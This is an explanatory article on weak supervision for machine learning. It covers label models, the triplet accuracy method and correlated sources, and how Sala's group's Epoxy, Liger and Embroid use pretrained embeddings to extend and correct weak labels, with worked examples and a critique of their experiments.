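# Frederic Sala's work on combining pretrained embeddings with weak supervision

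## How weak supervision works and where it runs short

Weak supervision is a way of producing training data for machine learning without labelling every example by hand. A developer gathers several cheap, error-prone sources of labels, such as keyword rules, existing models or a database, and a statistical procedure merges their output into one label per example. Its appeal is that it costs less than hand labelling. According to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), deep learning needs tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples for peak performance. When the data are medical images or scientific papers, only trained specialists can supply the labels.

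Frederic Sala is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He was previously a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's Hazy group, which developed several of the methods described below. He is also Chief Scientist at Snorkel AI, according to his company profile, *Fred Sala*. Snorkel AI grew out of this line of research, and researchers from the Stanford AI Lab founded it in 2019 to sell labelling software. According to Deutscher (2026), *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, the company switched to selling finished datasets in 2025 and now relies on tens of thousands of human experts.

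Sala's papers on embeddings and weak supervision are joint work led by others. Mayee Chen and Daniel Fu share first authorship of the 2022 paper that introduced Liger, a method for combining embeddings with weak supervision. Nicholas Roberts and Xintong Li are listed first on AutoWS-Bench-101, a benchmark from the same year.

### From rules to training labels

Suppose a developer wants to filter spam from the comments under music videos. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the Liger paper, illustrates this task with two rules, one labelling comments that contain "check out" as spam and the other labelling comments that contain "love" as not spam. Rules like these are called labelling functions, or "sources". Each one takes a single example and either votes for a label or abstains. A labelling function can be a few lines of code, a model trained for another task,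 or a crowd worker.

Both rules make mistakes. "I love my new channel, come and subscribe" gets a vote for not spam. "Check me out! I'm kyle" gets no vote because it does not contain the exact string "check out". A comment that contains both phrases gets conflicting votes.

A source's coverage is the share of examples it votes on. The introductory tutorial for Snorkel, the open-source system that Ratner and colleagues built, measures coverage on YouTube comments from 2014 and 2015. The "check out" rule covers 21.4% of the training comments. Shortening it to "check" raises coverage to 25.8%, but the rule then also matches "I'm only checking the views", which is harmless. The tutorial's final version allows other words between "check" and "out" and covers 23.4%.

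The developer then merges the labelling functions' votes. The simplest way is a majority vote, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Stronger Than You Think*. The alternative is a label model, which estimates statistically how reliable each labelling function is and gives the more reliable ones more weight. The merged label, called a pseudolabel, is usually a probability, such as an 84% chance of spam. Finally, the developer trains an ordinary classifier, the end model, on the pseudolabels.

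In the tutorial, ten labelling functions merged by majority vote reach 84.0% accuracy on test comments. The label model reaches 86.0%, and a simple end model trained on its pseudolabels reaches 94.4%. The end model does better partly because it uses the whole comment and can learn from words that no labelling function mentions. It can also classify comments on which every labelling function abstains. The label model has no votes to combine for those comments, and the tutorial's scoring breaks the tie at random. This is a toy dataset, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence. On more serious tasks, Ratner and colleagues found that modelling the labelling functions' accuracies improved the final predictions by 5.81% over combining the votes unweighted.

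### Estimating reliability without true labels

A label model can estimate how often each source is right from how often the sources agree with one another, without being given any correct answers. Fu, Chen, Sala and colleagues presented a fast way to do this, the triplet method, in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020).

A source's vote, λ, and the true label, Y, are each +1 for spam and −1 for not spam. The product λY is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. The source's accuracy parameter, a, is the average of λY over the comments the source votes on. It ranges from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (right half the time) to 1 (always right), and the source is right on a fraction (1 + a)/2 of its votes.

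Nobody can compute a directly, since Y is unknown. But consider the product for two sources:

(λ₁Y)(λ₂Y) = λ₁λ₂Y² = λ₁λ₂

Y² is always 1, so the unknown label drops out, and what remains is the product of two votes, which anyone can observe. Now assume that the two sources err independently of each other given the true label, and that each is as accurate on spam as on genuine comments. Then the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

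average of λ₁λ₂ = a₁a₂

That is one equation with two unknowns. A third independent source adds one unknown and two equations, which makes the system solvable:

a₁ = √( (average of λ₁λ₂) × (average of λ₁λ₃) / (average of λ₂λ₃) )

For the spam task, let source 1 be a function that contains both the "check out" and the "love" rule, source 2 a crowd worker, and source 3 an off-the-shelf model that guesses from the tone of the comment. Suppose the average products are 0.48 for sources 1 and 2, 0.32 for sources 1 and 3, and 0.24 for sources 2 and 3. (An average of 0.48 means that the two sources agree on 74% of the comments where both vote and disagree on 26%.) Then:

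- a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8
- a₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6
- a₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4

So the keyword function is right on 90% of its votes, the crowd worker on 80% and the tone model on 70%.

The parameters −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 would also produce the same products, so we cannot tell from agreement alone whether the three sources are good or usually wrong. The method rules out the second case by assuming that sources do better than chance. The simple version above also needs sources that can vote both ways, which is why the example puts the two keyword rules into one function. Two rules that only ever vote "spam" agree wherever they overlap, whatever the true label is, and the equation a₁a₂ = 1 then makes both look perfect. Each of the ten functions in the Snorkel tutorial can vote for only one label, so these equations would not work there without changes.

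Once the label model has the sources' accuracies, it combines their votes by Bayes' rule. Each vote for spam multiplies the odds of spam by that source's ratio of right to wrong votes, which is 9 for the first source, 4 for the second and about 2.3 for the third. Each vote against spam divides the odds by that source's ratio. The results below assume that half of all comments are spam.

| Source 1 (90%) | Source 2 (80%) | Source 3 (70%) | Majority vote | Label model: probability of spam |
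|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam | spam | spam | spam | 99% |
| spam | spam | not spam | spam | 94% |
| spam | not spam | spam | spam | 84% |
| spam | not spam | not spam | not spam | 49% |
| spam | not spam | abstains | tie | 69% |

With only three sources, the label model rarely overturns the majority. It mostly adds a measure of confidence. For example, the probability in the fourth row is close to 50%, so an end model that trains on probabilities will learn little from that row. The label model also breaks ties.

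In *Towards Interactive Weak Supervision with FlyingSquid*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) credit the idea of using three independent views of a hidden label to papers from 2013 and 2014. Their contribution was largely speed. The equations can be solved directly, while the group's earlier label models needed many small steps of numerical optimisation. On a task of detecting commercials in television news, the time to fit the label model fell from 265.6 seconds to 0.067.

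### When sources share their errors

Everything above depends on the sources making their mistakes independently, and in practice they often don't. *Data Programming* (2016), an early paper on the approach, reports that users tend to write labelling functions with clear dependencies among them. Two functions may call the same sub-routine or express nearly the same heuristic. In the Snorkel tutorial, whenever the "check out" rule votes on a comment, the "check" rule votes the same way.

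In the worked example, the estimates go badly wrong if the tone model is replaced with an exact copy of the crowd worker, who is right 80% of the time. The average product of sources 1 and 2 is still 0.48, and the average product of sources 1 and 3 is now 0.48 as well. Sources 2 and 3 always agree, so their average product is 1. The same formula then gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.48 / 1) = 0.48 and a₂ = a₃ = 1. The best source's estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, and the estimates for the crowd worker and the copy are both 100%.

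Ratner and colleagues describe a more extreme case, with five identical sources that are right half the time and five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all the sources are independent estimates the accuracy of the identical ones at 100% and the independent ones at 50%. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) reports a similar error on a real task, which was to find statements in text that a chemical causes a disease. As the researchers added copies of a random labelling function, the model that assumed independence gave that function a higher estimated accuracy.

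The usual remedy is to give the label model a list of which sources depend on each other, so that it builds its triplets only from independent ones. The user can write this list, or an algorithm can infer it from the votes. Sala worked on such an algorithm in 2019. But Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) show in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that modelling too many dependencies can cause substantial error, even when the assumed structure looks sensible. They also note that people who apply weak supervision frequently ignore dependencies.

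The same problem arises with large language models. Developers now often ask several models to judge an answer and then combine the verdicts, which is the same operation as merging votes from labelling functions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. At that correlation, the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

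*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), from Sala's group, models the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and hidden shared influences, such as a bias toward long answers. It reports up to 26.8% less error than existing ways of combining scores. To identify which hidden factor is quality, it assumes that quality causes the strongest variation common to all the judges, and it suggests using a small set of human ratings where that may be false. Some outside knowledge is still needed because the sources' votes alone cannot reveal a bias they all share.

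### Embeddings and the two gaps they might fill

An embedding is the long list of numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent an example, such as a comment. The models here are foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, like GPT-3 for text and CLIP for images. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each comment is a point in space, and the distance between two points measures how different the comments are in the model's representation.

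Embeddings are meant to place similar examples close together even when they look different. "Please check out my vidios" and "Subscribe to me and I'll subscribe back!!!" have almost no words in common, so a keyword rule that catches one will miss the other. A good embedding would place them near each other because both ask for an audience. But labelling functions are still needed to indicate which examples are spam, which the embedding alone doesn't do, and they don't measure similarity themselves. Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of signal complementary for roughly this reason, and they identify two weaknesses in standard weak supervision that embeddings might repair.

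One limitation is that the label model uses a single reliability figure per source for all the data. It assumes that once the votes are known, the content of the example gives no further information about the true label, which is rarely plausible. The "love" rule may work very well on comments about a song and poorly on comments from people promoting their own music ("you'll love my new track"). If 95% of its votes are right in the first group and 55% in the second, and the groups are equally large, the label model will estimate its accuracy at 75% everywhere. It then gives the rule's votes too little weight in the first group and too much in the second, where the rule is close to guessing.

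Estimating a separate accuracy for every comment does not work either, because each comment provides only one set of votes and the estimates would be mostly noise. It would be better to estimate accuracy for each group of similar comments, which requires a way to tell which comments are similar.

The other weakness is low coverage. Among the ten functions in the Snorkel tutorial, coverage runs from 3.5% to 35.8%, and some comments receive no votes. In the label model, a function that abstains on a comment contributes nothing to its pseudolabel, so a comment without any votes has no meaningful pseudolabel. The tutorial drops such comments before training the end model.

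A good end model can make up for part of this, as the jump from 86.0% to 94.4% suggests. But the end model learns only from the comments that the rules covered, which may differ from the rest, and training one is not always worth the effort. On two of three video tasks, Fu and colleagues got better results from the label model alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, was 94.3 against the end model's 91.9 for finding interviews in television news, and 87.3 against 82.8 for finding rallies in tennis broadcasts. Chen and colleagues also focus on using the label model's output directly. Without an end model to fill the gaps, an example with no votes gets no usable prediction.

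A comment without a vote can be given the vote of a nearby comment, but Chen and colleagues warn that this is risky when the distance measure places examples with different labels close together. Distances based on raw text or raw pixels often have this problem. For example, "check out my channel" and "check out that guitar solo" are similar strings, but only the first is spam.

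## How Epoxy and Liger use embeddings to improve weak labels

Epoxy deals only with low coverage. In *Train and You'll Miss It*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2020) set out to let developers edit a labelling function and see the effect within seconds. Training a deep end model to label the uncovered examples takes hours or days, so Epoxy labels them using an existing pretrained embedding instead. Liger (2022) raises coverage in the same way and also estimates each source's accuracy separately in different regions of the embedding space.

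### Borrowing votes from neighbours

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) illustrate the coverage problem in *Liger*, the slides of a talk on the method, with the comment "Rihanna is absolutely gorgeous in this video". Their three example rules look for "check out", "love" and "subscribe", so none of them votes on this comment.

Epoxy handles each source separately. When the "love" rule abstains on a comment, Epoxy finds the nearest comment on which the rule did vote. If that comment is within a chosen distance, called the radius, Epoxy copies the rule's vote from it. Otherwise the rule still abstains. For example, "Love this song" may be close enough to the Rihanna comment for that comment to receive the same vote, not spam. Epoxy never changes the rule's original votes and never copies a vote that was itself copied. The label model then combines the original and copied votes as usual.

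Embeddings usually serve as input features for a classifier, which must then find a boundary that separates spam from genuine comments across the whole space. A pretrained embedding may not allow a simple boundary. For example, spam could form dozens of small clusters with genuine comments in between. Epoxy uses the embedding only to measure distance. It requires nearby comments to share a label, which can be true in every cluster even if no simple boundary exists.

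Each source has its own radius because some votes are safer to spread than others. A larger radius raises coverage but also spreads votes to comments less similar to the original. In the Epoxy paper, Chen and colleagues conclude that it is best to extend the most accurate sources.

### Separate accuracy estimates for each cluster

Liger's algorithm has four steps:

1. **Extend the sources.** Where source i abstains, it takes the vote of the nearest example on which it did vote, provided that example lies within the radius rᵢ.
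2. **Split the data.** K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the embedding space into s clusters. It places s centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.
3. **Estimate accuracies.** Within each cluster, Liger applies the triplet method to the extended votes. It computes each source's accuracy parameter with every possible pair of other sources and averages the results.
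4. **Combine the votes.** For each example, Liger applies Bayes' rule with the accuracies and the class balance (the share of spam) of the cluster that contains it.

In symbols, the last step computes

P(y | votes, cluster C) ∝ P(y | C) × product over the voting sources of (1 ± aᵢ(C))/2

with a plus sign for each source that voted for y and a minus sign for each source that voted against it. With one cluster and no borrowing, this is the older label model of Fu and colleagues.

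An example based on the "love" rule from the previous section, which was right on 95% of its votes in one half of the data and 55% in the other, shows how much the clusters can help. In this example, the rule is source A and can vote either spam or genuine, while source B votes on the same comments and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Spam and genuine comments are equally common in each half. If the label model uses a single accuracy for each source, it follows A whenever the two disagree, so its labels are 75% correct overall. With one cluster per half, it follows A in the first half and B in the second, so its labels are 95% correct in the first and 70% in the second, an average of 82.5%.

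The probabilities improve too. When A votes for spam and B votes against it, the single-figure model gives a 56% chance of spam everywhere. The correct probability is 89% in A's good half and 34% in its bad half.

A single accuracy estimate for each source can also be wrong as an average. Suppose three sources are all right 95% of the time on the same half of the comments and 55% of the time on the other half, which gives accuracy parameters of 0.9 and 0.1. The average product of two sources' votes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the first half and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the second, or 0.41 overall. The triplet formula then gives √(0.41 × 0.41 / 0.41) ≈ 0.64, which corresponds to being right 82% of the time, but the true average is 75%. The estimate is too high because the sources do well on the same comments and the formula attributes all of their agreement to accuracy. The formula recovers 0.9 and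 0.1 when applied to each half separately.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Real data rarely divide into two uniform halves, so Liger relies on smoothness. Chen and colleagues define it with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance:

|P(y = 1 | x) − P(y = 1 | x′)| ≤ K_y × distance between x and x′

If K_y is 0.5, two comments at a distance of 0.2 can differ by at most 10 percentage points in their probability of being spam. A smaller K_y means a smoother embedding. Similarly, K_λ limits how fast a source's votes can change with distance, given the true label, and K_λ,0 limits how fast its probability of voting at all can change.

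Theorem 1 bounds the label model's error when sources borrow no votes. The error measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the true label). In natural-log units, called nats, always answering 50% costs 0.69. Apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n, the error has three parts:

- bias ≤ 2d(K_y + mK_λ + mK_λ,0)
- variance ≤ (ms/n) × [1 + 3α(1 − b²)(1/b⁴ + 2/b²) / (8b²(1 − a²))]
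- irreducible error = H(y | λ, x), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the votes and the example are known

Here d is the average diameter of a cluster, m the number of sources and n the number of unlabelled examples. The symbol b is the lowest average product of two sources' votes in any cluster, and a is the highest accuracy parameter. The factor α grows as sources abstain. A source that covers 5% of every cluster makes α at least 20.

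The bias arises because Liger treats every example in a cluster alike. Smaller clusters and a smoother embedding both reduce it. The variance comes from estimating accuracies on limited data. It grows with s/n because adding clusters leaves fewer examples for each estimate.

The theorem gives the direction of these effects but is too loose to use for choosing s. The three sources in the previous section's worked example have accuracy parameters of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so their lowest average product is 0.24. Even if they vote on every example, the bracketed term is about 5,730. Each cluster would then need about 172,000 examples to bring the variance bound below 0.1 nats, but the entire spam dataset has only 1,586 training comments.

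Chen and colleagues also tested the trade-off on simulated data. They generated 1,000 points from each of two distributions in which the sources had different accuracies. Using one set of estimates for all 2,000 points produced more error than using two clusters because it missed this difference. Four or eight clusters separated the distributions correctly but also produced more error than two, because they left too little data in each cluster. The simulation split the points along the true dividing line, but on real data, K-means has to find a useful division by grouping similar examples, without information about where the sources do well. In the talk, Chen gave the example of an embedding that separates comments on videos by female and male artists. That split would help only if the sources' accuracy differed between the two groups.

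### Choosing the radius

For borrowed votes, the relevant kind of smoothness is how often the true label changes within the radius. Let M(r) bound the share of a source's covered examples that have at least one uncovered example with a different label within distance r. Lemma 1 states that the accuracy parameter of the borrowed votes, āᵢ, satisfies

āᵢ ≥ aᵢ − (1 + βᵢ)M(rᵢ)

where aᵢ is the source's original accuracy parameter and βᵢ is its accuracy parameter on covered examples close to a change of label.

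The proof bounds the probability that a borrowed vote is wrong, which can happen in two ways. The source may be right about the neighbour while the point borrowing the vote has a different label, with probability at most M(1 + βᵢ)/2. Or the source may be wrong about the neighbour while both points have the same label, with probability at most (1 − aᵢ)/2. Adding the two bounds and converting the total error into an accuracy parameter gives the lemma.

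Theorem 2 then bounds the benefit of extending one source. The irreducible error falls by at least

2pᵢ(1 − p)² × āᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of all examples that newly receive a vote from this source, and p is the average probability that the other sources already give to the correct label there.

Suppose a source has a = 0.8 and β = 0.8, so it is right on 90% of its votes. Extending it covers another 20% of the data, where the other sources give the correct label a probability of 0.5 on average. In a smooth embedding with M = 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy parameter is 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.62, so at least 81% of borrowed votes are right. The guaranteed gain is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5² × 0.62² ≈ 0.038 nats. With M = 0.4, the guaranteed accuracy parameter falls to 0.08, barely better than guessing, and the guaranteed gain falls below 0.001 nats.

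A larger radius usually increases both pᵢ and M. The values below are invented, but they show how the guaranteed gain for a single source can rise and then fall as the radius grows.

| Radius | Newly covered share (pᵢ) | M | Guaranteed accuracy parameter | Guaranteed gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.038 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.029 |
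| Very large | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

Once M exceeds 0.44, the lower bound on accuracy is negative and there is no guarantee at all.

Borrowing votes also lowers the variance part of the error, because more votes give better estimates. It raises the bound on the bias, because the neighbour whose vote is borrowed may lie in a different cluster. In the terms for the sources' behaviour, the diameter d becomes d + 2r, where r is the largest radius.

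Chen and colleagues tested the radius trade-off on 10,000 simulated points in a square, labeled in a checkerboard pattern. They extended one of three sources. The gain was largest when that source was accurate and the checkerboard had few divisions. Extending the source too far made the results worse.

Both results need conditions that are missing from their statements. Lemma 1 measures label changes around the average covered example, but some covered examples have their votes extended to far more neighbors than others. For example, suppose a source is right on all 100 comments it covers, and only one of them has uncovered comments within the radius. If that comment has a thousand such neighbors, all with the opposite label, then M is 0.01 and the lemma guarantees an accuracy parameter of 0.98, even though every extended vote is wrong. The lemma holds only if the comments whose votes are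 extended are typical of those the source covers.

Theorem 2 has a similar problem with averages. Suppose that in half of the newly covered region, the other sources are already certain and the borrowed votes are always right, while in the other half, the other sources have no information and the borrowed votes are random. The borrowed votes then add no information. But the averages are ā = 0.5 and p = 0.75, and with pᵢ = 0.2 the formula still gives a gain of 0.006 nats. The guarantee holds only if a source's accuracy is unrelated to how certain the others are.

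The Epoxy paper gives one reason to expect smooth labels in a good embedding. Suppose a classifier trained on the embedding has error rate R and does no worse on close pairs than elsewhere. If its predictions differ for a fraction M_f of the pairs within distance r, then the true labels differ for at most a fraction M_f + 2R of those pairs. With M_f = 3% and R = 5%, the limit is 13%. When an audience member asked why a neural network's output should be smooth, Chen replied that spam and genuine comments should not be scattered at random across the embedding space. Whether that is true depends on the task. An embedding that groups comments mainly by artist or language could mix spam and genuine comments within each group.

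### Where the assumptions can fail

Liger assumes that sources err independently within a cluster. Chen and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the sources err independently on each example, but the derivation holds only if accuracies are roughly constant within the cluster. Otherwise, sources that are strong on the same examples can inflate the estimates, as in the three-source example, where they inflated one from 75% to 82%. Smaller clusters reduce this error, but Theorem 1 does not include it, because its variance term assumes that the triplet estimate approaches the cluster's true accuracy as the data grow.

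Borrowing can create new dependence between sources. Suppose three sources abstain on a comment and copy their votes from the same neighbour. If the comment's true label differs from the neighbour's, the copied votes tend to be wrong together. The sources still agree as often as they did on the neighbour, so the triplet method cannot detect the drop in accuracy. If each source has an accuracy parameter of 0.8 on the neighbours, and the comment's label differs from the neighbour's 20% of the time independently of the votes, the true parameter for the borrowed votes is 0.8 × (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.48. The sources are right 74% of the time but the estimate remains at 90%, so the label model will be overconfident on the comments that borrowing was meant to help.

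Liger also requires each source to be better than random in every cluster, whereas the older label model requires this only on average over the whole dataset. A source that is right 40% of the time in one cluster has an accuracy parameter of −0.2 in that cluster. Because Liger takes absolute values, it estimates the parameter as 0.2, which corresponds to 60% accuracy, and treats the source's votes as evidence for a label when they are evidence against it. If the other sources are good, the negative agreement rates would identify the bad source, but taking absolute values discards the signs.

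The triplet method also fits poorly when each source can vote for only one label, as in the Snorkel tutorial. Chen and colleagues note that their own sources have this limit in practice.

Finally, Bayes' rule requires the class balance of each cluster. It matters more within clusters than across the whole dataset because similar examples tend to share a label, so one class can dominate a cluster. If 90% of a cluster is spam, the prior odds of spam are 9 to 1, which affect the result as much as a spam vote from a source that is right 90% of the time. A comment in that cluster with no votes gets a 90% probability of being spam.

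### How many hand labels the methods need

Chen and colleagues present Liger as a way to use foundation models when users "lack access to any labeled data". The algorithm takes no labelled examples, but its inputs include the radii, the number of clusters and the class balances. In the experiments, all of these came from hand-labelled development sets, which ranged in size from 50 tweets about the weather to 9,479 examples for detecting commercials.

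The researchers tuned the radius first, searching for the best value shared by all sources and then adjusting it for some of them individually. With the radii fixed, they tried every number of clusters from one to ten. For spam, most rules' votes could extend from one comment to another if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.844 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction), while three rules had thresholds of 0.864, 0.854 and 0.804. The development set for this task has only 120 comments, so each one changes the measured accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and such small differences between thresholds could easily be due to a few comments.

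The settings do not carry over between embeddings either, so a developer who switches to a newer model would have to tune them again. On the weather tweets, Epoxy used a threshold of 0.87 for nearly all sources with embeddings from BERT, an earlier language model, while Liger used 0.2 with embeddings from GPT-3.

Clustering can leave little data for each estimate. The weather task has 187 unlabelled tweets and 103 sources, and the best number of clusters was three. Each cluster therefore has an average of 62 unlabelled tweets for estimating the accuracy of every source, and about 17 labelled tweets for estimating the class balance.

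The Epoxy paper also sketches a more principled way to set a radius, by choosing the value that maximises the theoretical lower bound on the gain. Most terms in the bound can be estimated from unlabelled data, but estimating how often labels change within the radius requires some true labels. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring this on the development set or deriving it from the error rate of a simple classifier on the embedding. Liger's experiments also used the development set to estimate class balances, although methods exist for estimating them without labels. These balances in effect form a small supervised classifier that predicts the majority label of each cluster, so some of the benefit of clustering may come from hand labels rather than better estimates of the sources' accuracy. A developer with the same labels could also train a classifier directly on the embedding, so judging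 Liger requires comparing it with that classifier.

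## When embeddings helped in the experiments

Chen and colleagues compare Liger with the older label model and with a classifier trained on the same development labels, using six tasks from earlier weak supervision papers. The three text tasks are Spam, Weather (whether a tweet about the weather is positive) and Spouse (whether a newspaper sentence describes two people as married). The three video tasks are Basketball (picking out basketball from clips of many activities), Commercial and Tennis.

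The text sources are mostly rules about words and phrases. The Basketball sources use an object detector and apply rules about things like how far a ball is from a person. The researchers embedded text with Ada, one of the GPT-3 models, and individual video frames with CLIP. These results are from 2022, and much stronger embeddings exist now.

### One task behind each average

Chen and colleagues report that Liger scores 14.1 points above the plain label model on average. It scores 11.8 points above a linear classifier trained on the embeddings with the label model's pseudolabels. The variant Liger-Adapter, which trains a linear classifier on both Liger's labels and the development labels, scores 7.2 points above a linear classifier trained on the development labels alone.

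| Task | Label model | Classifier on pseudolabels | Liger | Classifier on hand labels | Liger-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Weather | 78.0 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 17.1 | 52.2 | 15.7 | 49.6 |
| Basketball | 27.9 | 48.9 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| Commercial | 88.4 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Tennis | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

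*Spam and Weather scores are accuracy; the others are F1.*

The gain over the label model is 41.7 points on Basketball and averages 8.6 points on the other five tasks. The largest of those five gains, 20 points on Weather, is a difference of ten tweets in a test set of 50.

The Basketball gain came with a coverage increase of only 8.3 percentage points, the smallest of the six, whereas on Tennis Liger raised coverage by 32.5 points and the score by only 1.3. Basketball probably gained more because only 12% of its examples are positive, and F1 depends heavily on how many of those the labels find. For example, if 90% of the positive labels were correct both before and after, raising the share of basketball clips found from 17% to 57% would lift F1 from about 28 to 70 and require correct new votes on less than 5% of the data.

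Spouse also accounts for most of Liger-Adapter's lead over hand labels, which falls from 7.2 points to about 1.8 without it. The embeddings contribute little to the large lead on Spouse, since the plain label model, which doesn't use them, already beats the hand-label classifier by 31.3 points. The rules for spotting married couples were good, and a linear classifier on GPT-3 embeddings could not learn the task from the development set.

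Liger-Adapter also has the advantage of training on the hand labels directly, while Liger uses them only to choose its settings. Excluding Spouse, Liger averages 0.1 points below the hand-label classifier. It scores 8 points higher on Weather, a difference of four tweets, and 9.7 points lower on Basketball. Liger-Adapter closes the Basketball gap partly by training on fewer of Liger's pseudolabels when they are less than 75% accurate on the development set.

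### Better embeddings also helped the competing classifier

The comparison looked much better for weak supervision two years earlier, in the Epoxy paper. Chen and colleagues used the same six tasks, with BERT for text and two image-recognition networks, ResNet-101 and BiT-M, for video. Borrowing votes raised the label model's score by an average of 4.1 points across the nine combinations of task and embedding. Epoxy trained in half a second, compared with about 89 minutes for a deep end model, and came within 0.7 points of that model's average score.

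Epoxy with BERT and BiT-M embeddings beat a classifier trained on hand labels and fixed embeddings by 13.8 points on average, again excluding Spouse. This lead had disappeared by the time of the Liger paper. On Basketball, replacing BiT-M with CLIP raised the hand-label classifier's score from 22.8 to 79.3 and that of the method that borrows votes from 42.5 to 69.6.

The two papers trained their classifiers differently, which may explain part of the change. But there is good reason to expect the pattern, because Epoxy was designed for embeddings without a simple boundary between the classes, and a small set of hand labels is far more useful when the embedding does have such a boundary.

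### Borrowed votes did most of the work

Chen and colleagues also ran Liger with only one of its two parts, either borrowing votes from neighbours or estimating accuracies separately in each cluster.

| Task | Label model | Clusters only | Borrowed votes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Weather | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
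| Basketball | 27.9 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Commercial | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Tennis | 82.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Average gain over label model | – | 3.8 | 13.1 | 14.1 |

The last row is recomputed from the scores, which show a gain of 13.1 points from borrowed votes and 3.8 from clustering. The text of the version that Chen and colleagues posted as the camera-ready copy swaps these two figures. Once votes have been borrowed, adding clusters raises the average by only 1.1 points.

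Basketball accounts for much of this difference too. On the other five tasks, borrowing alone adds 7.3 points, clustering alone adds 5.8, and the two together add 8.6, so they seem to fix much the same problem. This may be because both give labels to examples without votes. Clustering does this through each cluster's class balance, which is estimated from hand labels.

Clustering alone lowered the score on Basketball by 6 points and on Tennis by 0.7. In both cases the researchers used two clusters, although using one would have matched the plain label model, which scored higher. Either two clusters scored higher on the development set but lower on the test set, or the search for this comparison did not include the one-cluster option. Basketball has only four sources, and splitting its data leaves fewer overlapping votes for each accuracy estimate.

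### Smoother embeddings gave larger gains

If borrowing works because neighbours share labels, Liger should do better with embeddings in which they share labels more often. Chen and colleagues measured this by taking each example and counting how many of the examples around it had a different true label. They then ran Liger on Basketball with four representations of the same frames:

| Representation | Liger's F1 on Basketball |
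|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 19.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.1 |
| BiT-M | 42.5 |
| CLIP | 69.6 |

CLIP was the smoothest of the four embeddings and gave the best score. Raw pixels did worse than the 27.9 scored with no embedding, a result the theory allows for.

Epoxy's scores on the same task are close, at 31.3 with ResNet-101 and 42.5 with BiT-M. The implementations differ, but both papers start from the same label model score of 27.9. Clustering added nothing to Liger's CLIP score on this task, so the rise from 27.9 to 69.6 comes almost entirely from borrowing votes, and most of that gain is due to the choice of embedding. Over all six tasks, borrowing alone added 5.1 points with BERT and BiT-M, and 13.1 with GPT-3 and CLIP.

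In the Spouse test, the researchers changed only the text that the model embedded. A sentence that names several people appears in the dataset once for each pair, and the correct label can differ between copies. The copies have identical embeddings, so no radius can separate them. The researchers added a question asking whether the two people in the pair are spouses. Liger's F1 was 48.5 without the question, 50.2 with it before the sentence, and 52.2 with it after the sentence. Placing the question after the sentence also gave the smoothest embeddings.

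This is better evidence for smoothness than the Basketball comparison, because the four image representations differ in many ways besides smoothness. The effect is much smaller, though, and each test covers a single task.

### Correcting a language model's answers

Epoxy and Liger don't change a source's original votes, even when they are wrong. *Embroid* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses neighbours to correct them. Its source is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about every example, such as whether a contract clause gives a right to audit.

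For each example, Embroid finds the ten nearest neighbours in an embedding and averages the language model's answers on them. The neighbourhood's vote is yes if that average is higher than the model's average over the whole dataset, and no if it is lower. Embroid repeats this in two or three embeddings from different pretrained models, since each may capture a different kind of similarity. A label model then uses the triplet method to estimate the accuracy of the original answer and of each neighbourhood vote, and combines the answer with the votes.

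Suppose the language model labels a comment genuine, but the neighbourhood votes in all three embeddings are for spam. If the language model is right 70% of the time and each neighbourhood vote 75%, and half of all comments are spam, the odds of spam are 3 × 3 × 3 / 2.33, or about 11.6 to 1. That is a 92% probability of spam, so Embroid changes the label to spam.

That calculation treats the votes as independent, which is optimistic because all of them come from the same language model. Guha and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the information that neighbourhood votes add for an example the model got wrong. With one prompt and one embedding, it is

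2(1 − p) × [1 − exp(−2k(β − 0.5)²) − 0.5]

where p is the probability that the original answer gives to the correct label, k is the number of neighbours and β is the share of neighbours whose answers match the example's true label. With p = 0.25, k = 10 and β = 0.7, the guaranteed gain is 0.076 nats. At ten neighbours, the bound is positive only if β is above about 0.69. More neighbours make the average less noisy but bring in examples that are further away, which can lower β.

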